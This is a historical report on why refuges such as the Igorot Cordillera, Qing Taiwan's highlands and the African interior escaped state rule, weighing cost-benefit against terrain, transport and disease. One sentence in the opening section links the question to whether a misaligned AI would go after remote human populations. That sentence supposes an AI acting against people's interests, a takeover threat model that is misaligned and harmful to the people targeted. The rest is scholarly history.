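# Whether historical refuges survived because states could not reach them or chose not to

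## What a refuge is, and how "could not" differs from "chose not to"

In this report, a refuge is a populated area that stayed outside the effective rule of a stronger state nearby, though it could lie well inside the borders on that state's own maps. Many strong states had refuges near them, in hills, forests, deserts and thinly settled interiors. Some of these stayed outside state rule for centuries while people on the nearby plains paid taxes and supplied labour.

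Scholars explain the survival of refuges in three main ways. One explanation is that states lacked the means to enter and hold these places. Another is that states could have taken them but judged that they weren't worth the effort. The third is that the inhabitants had their own political order, which resisted state rule or took its place. Why refuges survived also bears on whether a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, would go after remote human populations or leave them alone.

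The outcome looks the same whether a state could not take a refuge or chose not to. If a state advances to a line of hills and stays there for two hundred years, the line alone does not show whether its generals failed to cross the hills or never saw a reason to try.

Spain governed the lowlands of the Philippine island of Luzon from the 1570s until 1898. The Igorot peoples of the Cordillera Central, the mountains in the island's north, stayed largely outside its rule, and the last Spanish census still listed a third of the estimated mountain population as completely independent. In *The Igorot Struggle for Independence* (1972), William Henry Scott complained that history professors in Manila called this an accident, meaning either that the mountains were too much trouble to invade or that the Spanish did not want them.

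Scott thought neither explanation fitted the Spanish records. The Spanish had heard of the gold mines before they landed on Luzon, and they reached the mines around Baguio within five years of founding Manila. They built forts in the mountains in 1620, 1623, 1624 and 1668 but could not hold any of them for long. He argued that mountains as such did not keep Spain out, since Muslims defended their independence on tiny islands and open coasts, and some mountain villages welcomed Spanish rule. The historian John Leddy Phelan was less willing to settle on one cause. In a sentence that the website Igorotage reproduces, he attributed the failure of expeditions in 1591, 1608, 1635 and 1663 to both the "uncompromising hostility" of the mountaineers and Manila's reluctance to pay for a long occupation.

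Taiwan under China's Qing dynasty looks more like a case of choice. The Qing took the island in 1683, and after an uprising in 1721 their officials marked a boundary along the western foothills. The line ran the length of Taiwan and had 54 stone markers, according to Bookish Asia's review of Emma Jinhua Teng's book *Taiwan's Imagined Geography*. The National Palace Museum's *Demarcating and Dividing* describes the trenches and fortifications that followed. The government set up offices on its own side and forbade its subjects to travel to the other, so it had presumably chosen not to govern the land beyond. But settlers crossed anyway, and officials redrew the line higher up the slopes four times before the century ended.

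### Punish, conquer, govern

"Entering" a refuge can mean punishing, conquering or governing the people who live there. Punishing them means sending a force and withdrawing it, which requires soldiers and porters for a season. Conquering them means defeating them and occupying the place, which requires garrisons and supplies for as long as the occupation lasts. Governing them means taxing and administering them, which requires clerks, courts, roads and a population that stays in place. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, in *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa* (2000), separates the costs of conquest from those of consolidating rule for much the same reason.

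Tonglo, a village near Baguio, shows that a state could destroy a settlement without gaining control of its people. In 1755, as W. H. Scott tells it, a Spanish friar moved in and destroyed the villagers' idols, and a few months later they drove him out. Tonglo was only a day's hike from Spanish garrisons on the coast, but in 1759 three detachments of lowland soldiers took three weeks to reach it. They shelled it for five hours and burned it so completely that no trace of its location remains. Rather than surrender, the survivors moved deeper into the mountains, out of reach of anyone who might have taxed them.

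So a raiding column could reach Tonglo, but the state still could not govern it, and the raid left less there to govern. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the nearby Trinidad Valley, where Colonel Guillermo Galvey found 500 houses in 1829 and started burning them. By 1883, Scott reports, only 50 were left.

A military campaign against a region is weak evidence that the state meant to govern it, because some rulers choose to stop at punishment. Slater and Kim (2015), in *Standoffish States*, argue that governments often have little interest in administering the people they fight. One practice they describe is "militarised pacification", in which a state destroys its challengers by force and builds no routine administration afterwards. They hold that the Burmese state has treated its rebellious hills this way since independence in 1948. In British Malaya, the colonial government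 spent years trying to crush a communist uprising by force alone, and created the closely administered settlements called New Villages only after that failed.

A census can overstate a state's control. In 1898 the Spanish counted 120,444 pagans who recognised the king of Spain as their lord. W. H. Scott doubted that the figure meant much, because foreign travellers of the period mentioned a detachment of forty men wiped out on the march and two garrisons massacred during Sunday mass.

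### A decision rule

A simple rule helps to separate inability from unwillingness. It is a device for sorting cases, and no historian's theory. A state enters a refuge if:

**revenue + threat removed + value of forestalling rivals > cost of control**

Revenue means whatever the state can extract, such as taxes, labour, minerals or duties on trade. The threat removed is the harm the refuge would otherwise do, for instance by raiding or sheltering rebels. The value of forestalling rivals is the benefit of keeping another power from taking the place. The cost of control, which counts against these benefits, is the money, lives and attention the state needs to enter, hold and administer the area.

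The Qing acted in Taiwan for each of the three gains at some point. They annexed the island mainly to remove a threat, because the Zheng family had used it as a base for attacks on the mainland. The Jackson School of International Studies' *The Real Reason for How Taiwan Became Chinese* (2025) concludes that strategic anxiety chiefly persuaded the young Kangxi emperor. *Taiwan in the Chinese Imagination, 17th-19th Centuries* recounts that many of his contemporaries thought the annexation a waste of imperial resources.

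Pressure from foreign rivals later helped change Qing policy. In 1871 inhabitants of southern Taiwan killed 54 shipwrecked sailors from the Ryukyu Islands, and in 1874 Japan sent troops to punish them. According to *The Administrative and Fiscal Reforms of Liu Ming-ch'uan in Taiwan, 1884–1891* (2011), this crisis made the court sharply aware that land without Chinese administration would tempt Japan and other foreign powers. Revenue was another motive, since Western merchants had arrived in search of camphor, which came from the mountain forests. Toulouse-Antonin Roy attributes the Qing push into the mountains to both the camphor trade and the Japanese expedition. The government replaced its old quarantine with a policy of "opening up the mountains", and the National Palace Museum records violent clashes with the indigenous peoples between 1875 and 1895.

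With the rule in place, the two explanations separate. "Could not" means that the cost of control exceeds everything the state can mobilise. "Chose not to" means that the state can afford the cost, but the cost exceeds the return. Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations:

| | Return exceeds cost | Cost exceeds return |
|---|---|---|
| **State can afford the cost** | It enters | It chose not to enter |
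| **State cannot afford the cost** | It could not enter | It could not enter, and had no reason to |

Suppose control of a range of hills costs 100 and the most a king can raise is 60. If the hills would return 150, the king has good reason to try, but he will fail. If they would return only 40, he never tries and never learns that he would have failed. This second case, in the bottom right of the table, may well be common, because poor states often faced poor hills. Such cases cannot show whether the access account or the cost account is correct.

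The rule also applies separately to each level of action. Burning a village may remove a threat for some years with modest effort, whereas collecting steady revenue usually requires governing the area. A ruler can therefore have good reason to punish a refuge every decade but never conquer it. Even a punitive attack had to satisfy the rule. When an officer proposed attacking the Igorots in 1796 and promised an easy victory, the governor told him not to forget to estimate the pensions for the widows and mothers of the dead (W. H. Scott tells the story).

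Scholars disagree about which gain rulers care about most. Slater and Kim read the political scientist James C. Scott as treating the extraction of resources as the state's basic aim. They think the basic aim is to prevent political challenges to the centre. If they are right, rulers could leave a quiet refuge alone even if it might have yielded a decent tax, because entering it risked provoking a challenge.

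### Why the line blurs

The amount of money a state can raise is not fixed. The Qing fought the Zunghars, a Mongol empire to their west, from the mid-seventeenth century to the mid-eighteenth. Perdue (2018), in *Owen Lattimore*, describes how the Qing transformed their fiscal, communication and administrative systems during the struggle. A war whose cost exceeds the budget at the start may be affordable two generations later because the rulers wanted victory badly enough to rebuild the state.

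Spain never made that kind of effort in Luzon. By W. H. Scott's figures, it never kept more than 2,000 Spanish soldiers in the Philippines, although the tribute-paying population grew tenfold between 1572 and 1872, to five million. The largest early expedition he describes, in the 1620s, took 85 Spaniards and 1,750 Chinese, Japanese and Filipinos into the mountains and came back with samples of gold. Control of the Cordillera may have been beyond the means of the governor in Manila. The Spanish crown never committed enough to find out whether it was beyond its own means, even though King Philip III had told the archbishop of Manila that the Igorot mines were the chief remedy for the royal treasury.

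Rulers also act on estimates that can be badly wrong. A Ming emperor invaded Mongolia in 1449 and became the Mongol khan's prisoner. Spanish officials in Luzon erred in the other direction, at first tolerating Igorot smuggling of tobacco, a government monopoly, because they thought little money was at stake. By 1836 they had discovered that tobacco taxes in the two Ilocos provinces were down by 66 per cent. Scott gives this loss as the reason for Galvey's campaigns of 1829 to 1839, but the campaigns began seven years before the date he gives for the discovery, so officials must have had some idea of the loss earlier.

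Past failure also shapes the estimates. The Spanish government sent no more expeditions to the gold mines after 1668 because the earlier ones had cost so much and produced so little. Someone who looked only at the following century might conclude that the state did not care. The government did choose to stop, but it based that choice on how badly earlier expeditions into the mountains had gone.

The inhabitants can change both the cost of control and the revenue a conqueror can expect. The Igorots raised the cost by blocking passes, keeping their trails secret and killing Igorots who guided the enemy. They lowered the expected revenue by retreating to remoter and poorer ground, though this caused them great hardship. James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) builds a general theory on behaviour of this kind. In a passage published by the Berlin arts centre HKW, he suggests that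 mobility, shifting cultivation and loose social structure, which valley people took for backwardness, may be ways of keeping the state at a distance. But the Igorots also raided tribute-paying lowlanders for heads, slaves and ransom, and every raid gave Manila a stronger reason to come.

Herbst has a more basic objection to simple cost models of expansion, which is that they treat the international system as fixed. Rulers can change that system, and with it what control over territory means. If neighbouring rulers agree to respect one another's borders regardless of who actually governs the land inside them, a state no longer needs soldiers in the hills to keep rivals out. The state then gains less by entering the hills, even though the terrain and the people there have not changed.

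### What each account predicts

If the access account is right, the record should show rulers spending men and money on attempts that failed, because they wanted the place and could not take it. States should then enter soon after better transport, medicine or weapons reduce what James C. Scott calls the friction of terrain. A rise in the land's value should lead to more attempts but not more success. Luzon fits fairly well. The Spanish kept no permanent garrison on the Cordillera before the Remington rifle replaced muskets that were almost useless in wet weather. W. H. Scott dates the permanent posting of troops in Kalinga and Ifugao, two of the most resistant areas, to the 1890s.

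If the cost account is right, states should make few serious attempts to enter a refuge. They should enter when the place becomes more valuable while technology stays the same, and rule it thinly afterwards, because rulers establish only as much control as the return justifies. The Qing change of policy after 1874 fits this account, because the mountains were no easier to cross than before but a rival had shown an interest in them. The later evidence is less clear. According to Roy, the Qing programmes to assimilate the mountain peoples failed, which suggests that the cost had been high all along. Japan later enclosed the northern highlands with a line of armed posts, and *From Wet Diplomacy to Scorched Earth* (Barclay 2017) describes how Japanese forces extended this line and moved it inward between 1903 and 1915.

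If a state entered a refuge once it became cheaper to reach, that alone does not show that the state had been unable to enter before. Cheaper travel also lowers the cost of control for a ruler who could have entered earlier but chose not to. Better evidence comes from whether the state had already tried and failed, and from what happened in places that became more valuable but no easier to reach.

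If the self-government account is right, local political organisation should affect which places stay independent even where land and access are equal. W. H. Scott compares two villages in the mountains south of the Cordillera. Buhay stood on rocks so steep that people needed ladders to climb up, yet it always welcomed the Spanish. Aritao, six kilometres away, lay in an open plain, and its people fought the Spanish off from behind stone walls until 1745. From terrain alone, one would expect the reverse. However, this is only one pair, and Scott picked it to make his point.

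It is also unclear which kind of organisation should help. Strong leaders can muster a defence, but they also give a conqueror someone to bargain with. Indirect rule depends on finding such people, because the state governs through local strongmen who cooperate. A village with no chief may be easy to defeat but very hard to rule. To test the account fairly, researchers therefore have to examine what local institutions did when the state arrived, as well as how many layers of authority they had.

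## The case that control cost more than it was worth

The Greek geographer Strabo, writing no later than about 18 CE, saw little reason for Rome to return to Britain, which was still outside the empire. Julius Caesar had landed there in 55 and 54 BCE, lost many of his ships and gone home with hostages, slaves and booty. Strabo reckoned that Rome would need at least one legion (about 5,000 men) and some cavalry to collect tribute from the Britons, and that "the expense of the army would offset the tribute-money" (reproduced in Harland, 2022, *Britons and Iernians (Irish)*).

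Strabo also counted what Rome was already earning. British chieftains had made friends with the emperor Augustus and paid heavy duties on their trade with Gaul, selling grain, cattle, metals, hides, slaves and hunting dogs and buying ivory, amber and glass. If Rome demanded tribute as well, it would have to lower the duties. The tribute would only cover the cost of the army, so the treasury would be worse off by the lost customs revenue. In an earlier book of the same work, Strabo wrote that the Romans could have taken Britain but faced no threat from it, because the Britons were too weak to cross the sea and attack them.

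The historian Appian wrote in the second century CE, after Rome had conquered most of Britain. In the preface to his Roman history (*Appian, Preface 1* and *Appian, Preface 2* on the website Livius), he says that the Romans took the better and larger part of the island, "not caring for the remainder", and that even the part they held was of little use to them. He gives no sum like Strabo's.

Appian's remarks about other peoples are better evidence that control cost more than it was worth. He had seen ambassadors in Rome offer their nations to the emperor as subjects, and the emperor refused them because they were poor and would be of no use. Rome could have acquired these peoples without crossing a mountain range or winning a battle, so the emperor presumably wanted to avoid the expense of protecting and administering them afterwards. However, Appian doesn't name the peoples, and he tells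 the story to illustrate how prudent the emperors were.

He also says that Rome spent more on some of its subject nations than it received from them, because the Romans thought it dishonourable to give them up. This is hard to reconcile with the cost account. Strabo's calculation left out honour, which may be why it failed as a forecast. In 43 CE, about a generation after Strabo wrote, the emperor Claudius invaded Britain, and for the rest of his reign he celebrated the conquest as a victory in unknown lands.

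There are other reasons to be careful with Strabo. The historian Gambash notes that the passage may have been polemical, and that it suited the emperor Tiberius, who was reluctant to expand. Augustus had been less reluctant. The historian Cassius Dio mentions three occasions on which he started a campaign against Britain, the first of which was interrupted by unrest in Dalmatia. Gambash attributes the century of inaction between Caesar and Claudius partly to the Roman belief that the Ocean was the edge of the inhabited world. Dio reports that soldiers in Gaul mutinied on the eve of Claudius's invasion because they did not want to fight beyond that edge.

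Appian's remark that Rome did not care for the rest of the island may also be an excuse for failure rather than a description of policy. Roman generals did campaign in the north, and Tacitus praised his father-in-law's exploits there and criticized earlier governors for not pushing on. W. H. Scott suspected a similar excuse in the claim that Spain never wanted the Cordillera.

### Herbst's argument

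Jeffrey Herbst gave the cost account its best-known modern form in his book *States and Power in Africa* (2000), which opens with the chapter *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*. His starting point is that Africa had few people for its size. By his figures, sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 18 per cent of the world's land, but the whole continent held only 5 to 7 per cent of the world's population in 1900. A ruler who wanted to govern a given number of people therefore had to cover far more ground than a ruler in Europe, and pay for it. His population densities, in people per square kilometre, give an idea of the difference. The last column divides each region's figure for 1900 by the one for sub-Saharan Africa:

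| Region | 1500 | 1750 | 1900 | 1975 | Multiple of sub-Saharan density, 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46.4 | 78.3 | 118.2 | 294.8 | 26.9 |
| Europe | 13.7 | 26.9 | 62.9 | 99.9 | 14.3 |
| China | 13.4 | 22.2 | 45.6 | 91.1 | 10.4 |
| South Asia | 15.2 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 100.3 | 8.7 |
| North Africa | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 2.1 |
| Former USSR area | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 13.6 | 1.0 |
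| Latin America | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 0.8 |

In 1900 sub-Saharan Africa had about 4.4 people per square kilometre and Europe had 62.9. Africa did not reach the density Europe had in 1500 until around 1975. Herbst calculated most of these densities from the midpoints of another scholar's estimates, so the early figures are rough, but a fourteenfold gap would remain large even if the estimates were well off.

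Herbst thinks two features of the land made this worse: its variety and the difficulty of transport. A single West African country may run from coast through forest and savannah to near-desert, and a way of governing that works among settled forest farmers may be useless among herders who move with the rains. A ruler there has to pay for several systems of control, where a European ruler could reuse one. Transport is difficult because Africa has a short coastline for its size, and rapids and seasonal shallows interrupt most of its rivers. People in northern Africa had wheeled vehicles in ancient times but gave them up because nobody could afford to build roads over such distances.

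Herbst argues that open land was available to everyone in most of precolonial Africa, so rulers had little reason to conquer more of it. Kings went to war often, but mainly to seize people, cattle and treasure. A king who wanted more subjects could march captives home, which saved him the expense of governing the place where they had lived. Herbst sees the slave trade, especially in the eighteenth century, as part of how African states grew. People living in a refuge outside a king's administration were still within reach of his raiders, and he had less reason to spare them than to spare his own taxpayers.

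The last step concerns neighbouring states. In Europe, population growth made land scarce from the fifteenth century onwards, and conquering it became worth the money and men it took. Rulers then had to hold their remote provinces or lose them to somebody else, and they kept fortified border zones even where these ran at a loss. The habit persisted, and Lord Salisbury, prominent in the European scramble for Africa, complained that his military advisers would garrison the moon to prevent an attack from Mars. According to Herbst, African rulers did not face this pressure to the same degree, and in the colonial and independence periods governments went to great lengths to avoid wars of conquest. They could therefore decide area by area whether governing would bring in more than it cost.

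Herbst denies that this is geographical determinism. Leaders had several options, he argues, and he treats the environment as fixed so that he can study how they chose among them. He does expect density to matter, and points to the Ethiopian highlands and the Great Lakes region, where many people lived close together and states had their longest history. (Other researchers have since tested this claim statistically.)

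### How density changes the sign of the return

A small example shows why population density can decide whether an area is worth governing. The two densities come from Herbst's table, but the tax and cost figures are invented.

Imagine two districts of 1,000 square kilometres each. To govern either one, a state needs a post with an officer and some police, and a network of tracks. These cost 10,000 coins a year however many people live there. Each inhabitant pays one coin in tax, and collecting it costs a fifth of a coin.

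| | Sparse district | Dense district |
|---|---|---|
| People per square km | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Population | 4,400 | 62,900 |
| Tax collected | 4,400 | 62,900 |
| Cost of collection | 880 | 12,580 |
| Fixed cost of the post | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Yearly result** | **−6,480** | **+40,320** |

The people in the two districts are equally rich and equally obedient, and the land is equally easy to cross. The state still loses money in the sparse district and makes a large profit in the dense one, because the same overhead is spread over 4,400 people in the first and 62,900 in the second. Governing each person costs about 2.5 coins a year in the sparse district and 0.36 in the dense one.

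In general terms, the yearly return per square kilometre is:

**density × (tax per person − collection cost per person) − fixed cost per square kilometre**

With these figures, the state breaks even at 12.5 people per square kilometre. Rough or varied country raises the fixed cost, so a district there needs a higher density to break even. If better transport halved the fixed cost, the state would still lose 1,480 coins a year on the sparse district. But a mine that paid the state 8,000 coins a year would turn the loss into a gain of 1,520, even without better transport.

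The formula also has a limit that Herbst's argument tends to obscure. If the inhabitants resist so well that collecting the tax costs more than the tax brings in, the bracket becomes negative, and a denser population makes the loss larger. Density attracts rulers only where they can collect taxes at a reasonable cost, which depends on how the inhabitants govern themselves as well as on how many there are.

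### Conquest now, administration later

So far the example covers only the yearly cost of governing. Herbst distinguishes several kinds of cost that leaders face when they expand. Some, mostly the costs of conquest, are immediate and unavoidable. Others depend on how ambitious the expansion is. A state can expand a little beyond its existing base with the soldiers and officials it already has, but it needs a whole new set of resources to expand into distant territory. A third group, mostly the costs of consolidating rule through roads, telecommunications and local government, can be put off, sometimes for decades.

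Suppose conquering either invented district has a one-time cost of 30,000 coins. The dense district's surplus repays this within the first year, but the sparse district never repays it, and every year of full administration adds another 6,480 coins to the loss. A ruler who has conquered the sparse district anyway, perhaps for glory or to please an ally, does best to put off building the administration for as long as possible, so his officials may rarely visit a district his army has defeated.

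Herbst thinks the gap between conquest and consolidation was wider in Africa than in Europe. European kings who fought over land had to raise taxes, enlist soldiers and build infrastructure, and they could use much of this apparatus to govern after the war ended. African wars were mostly not about territory and left no such apparatus behind, so a victorious ruler who wanted to administer the defeated area had to start almost from nothing.

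This is also why he rejects the simplest economic models of expansion. His example is *The State as a Firm* (1979) by Richard Auster and Morris Silver, which applies the theory of the firm to states. In their model, a growing state spreads the expense of its court, treasury and army over more people, so the average cost of ruling falls at first. The state should stop growing when distance and variety begin to push that average up again.

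Herbst objects that rulers can change what counts as control, as European governments did when they divided Africa, whereas a small firm has to accept the market price. If rulers set the standard low, a state can claim land far beyond the point where governing it is worth the cost. The simple model predicts a single edge where expansion stops, but Herbst's version allows administration to end well inside the border shown on the map.

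His objection is good, but it makes the cost account harder to test. If rulers weigh costs against benefits and can also redefine what they are paying for, the theory will fit almost any pattern of thin rule. A better test needs cases in which the benefit of control changed for an independent reason, and Herbst offers one from the colonial period.

### Coastal capitals and settler colonies

European powers conquered most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, but the location of their capitals suggests they had little interest in administering the interior. Herbst reports that 28 of the 44 colonial capitals were on the coast by 1900. A port made it easy to communicate with Europe but was a poor base for governing people hundreds of kilometres inland. The British ruled Nigeria from Lagos, which had 18,000 inhabitants in 1901, although the inland city of Ibadan had about 200,000. They ruled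 the Gold Coast from Accra rather than Kumasi, an older centre of power in the interior. Officials governed two colonies from outside their borders, Mauritania from Saint-Louis and Bechuanaland (now Botswana) from Mafeking.

The location of a capital is indirect evidence, because a government can rule a large interior from a port if it builds roads and sends out officials. Colonial powers that arrived by sea would also have found a port convenient whether or not they planned to rule the interior. But Herbst also cites work on the countryside itself. The historian Catherine Coquery-Vidrovitch found that colonial penetration had barely begun at the start of the twentieth century, and the economist W. Arthur Lewis concluded that the countryside had no continuous politics before the Second World War. By then most colonial governments had had about half a century to extend their administration,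 and railways, rifles and telegraphs had long existed.

A few colonies, almost all in southern Africa, were exceptions. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, a fairly large group of white settlers meant to stay for good, while most other Europeans in the colonies expected to go home. The settlers wanted land and protection from market competition, and the state they created was, in Herbst's words, "remarkably efficient and brutal". It took land from many Africans and extended its power across the territory far more thoroughly than governments elsewhere did.

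This comparison separates motive from means better than most of the evidence does. Southern Rhodesia belonged to the same empire as Nigeria and the Gold Coast, in the same decades, with the same weapons and machines for sale. If Britain had been unable to govern the African interior, settlers' wishes should have made little difference. Yet once enough Europeans had a stake in the land, a far-reaching administration proved possible there. Control in the other colonies therefore seems to have been limited by how much it was worth to those who would have had to pay for it.

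The end of colonial rule also supports this case. African movements had to fight wars of liberation in Zimbabwe, Angola, Mozambique and Namibia, where settlers had something to lose. Herbst writes that the transfer of power was astonishingly peaceful in most other colonies.

Still, settlers changed the cost of control as well as the return. They could serve as officials, policemen and soldiers who already lived in the country, and they paid taxes. Herbst says the settler states had both "the motivation and the ability to fight for power", which concedes that motive was not the only difference. Europeans also tended to settle where they could expect to stay healthy and farm, so the settler colonies may have been easier to govern from the start. The comparison supports the cost account but does not completely isolate motive.

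### Objections from Australia and from colonial violence

In *Political Science as an Obstacle to Understanding the Problem of the State* (2004), a hostile review, the political scientist Michael Chege attacks Herbst's link between population density and state power. Chege argues that if Herbst were right, Australia should be one of the most politically desolate places on earth. It has about two people per square kilometre, compared with 28 in sub-Saharan Africa at the time of the review, and only 7 per cent of its soil is arable. It has fought no border wars in a century of independence. Yet it has a strong state, which Chege credits to the people who built it.

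Australia refutes any claim that a low average density makes a strong state impossible. It is weaker evidence against the arithmetic above, because averages can mislead, and by Chege's own figures nearly 60 per cent of Australians live in the south-eastern corner of the country. A government that can tax most of its people in one small area can use the surplus to pay for posts in the desert. Australia is also a settler society, so it resembles Herbst's exception more than his rule. The case still shows that the sparse district in the example need not pay for itself if the state is rich enough elsewhere and has some reason to want it.

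Chege also accuses Herbst of treating the conquest of Africa as peaceful. In the chapter discussed here, Herbst applies that description to decolonisation, but the violence Chege describes is still relevant. During Britain's conquest of the Kenyan highlands in 1902, the officer Richard Meinertzhagen recorded an order to kill every living thing except children. German colonial forces exterminated Herero people in what is now Namibia. Governments with few officials in the interior could still send soldiers there to kill. The low return on governing people therefore gave them little protection from a state that wanted to punish them or take their land.

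### Where the cost account leans on access

Besides weighing cost and benefit, Herbst writes that Africa's "daunting" geography is one reason Europeans colonised it only in the late 1800s, despite its closeness to Europe. They had found it easier to colonise Latin America hundreds of years earlier, though it was much farther away. This is at least partly a claim about access, because it leaves open whether rapids, deserts and distance made the interior impossible for Europeans to colonise or only not worth colonising.

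His own table adds to the problem. In 1500 Latin America had 2.2 people per square kilometre and sub-Saharan Africa had 1.9. On density alone, the two regions should have looked about equally unattractive to a European king, but Europeans conquered Latin America centuries earlier. A defender of the cost account can point out that continental averages hide dense areas such as central Mexico, and that American silver raised the return on conquest. But that reply relies on where people and minerals were, rather than on sparse population itself. The alternative is that Europeans could enter the American interior in the sixteenth century but not the African one.

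Even Chege, who dislikes the whole theory, summarises Herbst as saying that the colonial powers pretended to govern from border to border because they "lacked the coercive capacity" to do it. If that is a fair reading, part of Herbst's argument supports the access account. That description fits the colonial governments in Africa better than the empires behind them. A governor with a few hundred police could not administer a large territory, but a ministry in London or Paris had decided how many police he would get.

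The cost account is harder to apply to the years after independence. Many African governments made progress in extending their administration, but the economic crisis that began in the late 1970s reduced their revenue. Herbst reports that tax collectors, census takers and agricultural advisers disappeared from many rural areas. In 1998 a parliamentary report on Zimbabwe's army, long regarded as one of the more competent on the continent, found that only 5 per cent of its vehicles worked and that one brigade had put 70 per cent of its soldiers on forced leave for at least a year to save money. Settlers had once built a far-reaching state in Zimbabwe. Its government may still have wanted to control the countryside, but it was running out of the means to do so.

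## The case that terrain, distance and disease kept states out

The strongest form of the access account is that some states wanted a place and were willing to pay for it but still failed to control it, because their soldiers and officials ran out of food or because disease killed them and their animals faster than the state could replace them. Zimbabwe's army in the 1990s is a weaker example, since a bigger budget could have fixed its shortage of money.

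### How far an ox can haul grain

James C. Scott starts with the limits of transport by ox cart. A team of oxen pulling grain over flat ground eats the equivalent of its whole load in less than 250 kilometres, so a court that feeds its soldiers, craftsmen and officials this way has to be close to the farmers who grow the grain.

Deliveries become wasteful well before 250 kilometres. If the oxen eat at a steady rate, they have eaten 40 per cent of the load after 100 kilometres. If the carter also sets aside grain for the return journey, he can deliver only 20 per cent of the load at 100 kilometres and nothing at 125.

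The figure depends on the size of the cart and on whether the animals can graze along the road. Scott concedes in a note that free pasture would change the calculation, since the oxen might arrive fatter than they left. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a blog series on how armies fed themselves before railways, puts the load of a large two-horse wagon at 1,000 kilograms. The horses and driver would take 100 days to eat that if the horses could graze, and about 50 if they could not. Scott's bullock carts carried only 240 to 360 kilograms. At the blog's rate for horses without grazing, 20 kilograms a day, a 300-kilogram load would last 15 days. A cart travelling 17 kilometres a day would cover roughly Scott's range in that time. His figure therefore looks about right for a small cart on a road without pasture, but too low for a large wagon in grassy country.

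Hills shorten the range because animals need the same amount of food each day however far they travel. A person on flat, dry ground walks about 24 kilometres a day. In January 1892, in the dry season, a British lieutenant named Ainslie led a hundred military police and a train of mules through the Shan states, in the hills of eastern Burma. By Scott's reckoning, he averaged barely 13 kilometres a day. He took no wheeled vehicles, presumably because the tracks were too narrow. Even if a cart could have kept up with him, its range would have fallen from 250 kilometres to about 135.

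When the radius a state can reach shrinks, the area it can reach shrinks by a larger proportion. If the radius falls to 54 per cent of what it was, as in this example, the area falls to 29 per cent. Scott gets a similar result from a map of walking times around the Shan town of Mung Yang, where slopes cut the area within reach to less than a third of what it would be on level ground.

The monsoon made the roads impassable from about May to October. Scott estimates that a kingdom shrank in those months to between a quarter and an eighth of its dry-season size. A kingdom with a radius of 120 kilometres would have shrunk to a radius of 42 to 60 kilometres. Tax collectors and armies stayed at home during the rains, and people in the hills knew roughly when they would return.

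These limits applied much less to boats. Scott cites one calculation that moving goods by sea in thirteenth-century Europe cost 5 per cent of what it cost by land. This is why Burmese kings could govern towns far down the Irrawaddy river but not the Shan hills, which were closer to their capitals.

### Why an army could not bring enough food

Like the carter, an army was limited by how much food it could carry. A Roman soldier carried about 55 kilograms, of which about 43 were weapons, armour and equipment, so he had room for about ten days' food. ACOUP reports a calculation for thirty infantrymen who find no food on the way but can graze their horses. One wagon doubles their range, from about 190 kilometres to 390. They need six wagons to reach about 640 kilometres, and doubling that distance would take more wagons than men. In practice an army could carry about six weeks' food at most,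 and only at great expense.

An army on a longer campaign had to take food from the people along its route, which was hard in a refuge. Hill farmers planted small, scattered plots and often grew root crops, which soldiers could not seize as easily as a field of ripe grain. Wagons also needed proper roads, and only pack animals could use the narrow paths through hills and forests, according to ACOUP. A rich king could not solve the problem by sending more men, because a larger army used up a poor district's food sooner.

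For these reasons, Scott thinks a determined state could punish people in remote hills but not occupy their land for long. It could burn their houses and crops in the dry season, but a garrison left behind without allies in the hills would have to retreat or starve once the rains cut off its supplies.

The British met this difficulty while conquering upper Burma in the 1880s. They wanted the district of Minbu and had sent troops to clear it of rebels, but the rains forced the troops to withdraw. By the end of August the rebels held the whole western part of the district and the British kept only a narrow strip along the river. Disease in the waterlogged country below the hills then ruled out large operations until the end of the year.

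### Disease on the West African coast

European ships could reach West Africa easily enough, and European traders had been there for centuries, but many of the Europeans who landed soon died. *The White Man's Grave* (Curtin 1961) estimates that of every 1,000 Europeans who arrived in the later eighteenth century, between 300 and 700 died within a year. Those who survived the first year died at a rate of perhaps 80 to 120 per 1,000 a year.

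Malaria was probably the main killer. The local mosquitoes spread it very efficiently, and the local parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, causes one of the deadliest forms of the disease. A newcomer was almost certain to get an infective bite within a year, and in some areas people got a hundred or more. West African children caught malaria soon after birth, and many died of it. Survivors acquired a resistance that lasted as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them, so local adults were rarely very ill. Yellow fever was also less dangerous to locals, because it was milder in children and left survivors immune for life, but epidemics struck the Europeans every five to ten years.

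To see how such losses would affect an occupation, suppose a government wants to keep 1,000 soldiers on the coast and replaces the dead once a year. Half of the newcomers die in their first year, which is the middle of Curtin's range, and a tenth of the survivors die each year after that.

| Year | Newcomers | Survivors of earlier years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
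| 3 | 300 | 700 | 220 |
| 4 | 220 | 780 | 188 |
| 5 | 188 | 812 | 175 |

After five years, the government has lost about 1,380 men to keep 1,000 in place, even without any fighting. The yearly toll falls because more of the garrison has survived a first year. But if the government sends a new force to conquer the interior, or brings its veterans home, losses return to the first-year level at the top of the table.

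Actual European ventures in West Africa went about as badly. In April 1792, 269 colonists left England to settle the island of Bulama, off the coast of what is now Guinea-Bissau. By November 1793, all but nine had died or deserted. Three governors of Sierra Leone died in three successive years from 1826 to 1828. In 1830 the British government decided, mainly for medical reasons, to withdraw as many Europeans from Sierra Leone as it could and eventually to give their posts to men of African descent. It never fully did so, partly because the navy needed a base for its patrols against the slave trade.

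Historians disagree about how high the death rate usually was. Feinberg (1974), in *New data on European mortality in West Africa*, found that just under 20 per cent of the Dutch West India Company's European staff on the Gold Coast died each year between 1719 and 1760, and suggested that historians might need to lower their estimates. Some of the worst figures come from unusual groups. Curtin reports 483 deaths per 1,000 a year among enlisted European troops in 1819–36, but some of these men were serving in Africa in place of a punishment, and an official report of the time described many of them as "of the most degraded class of soldiers".

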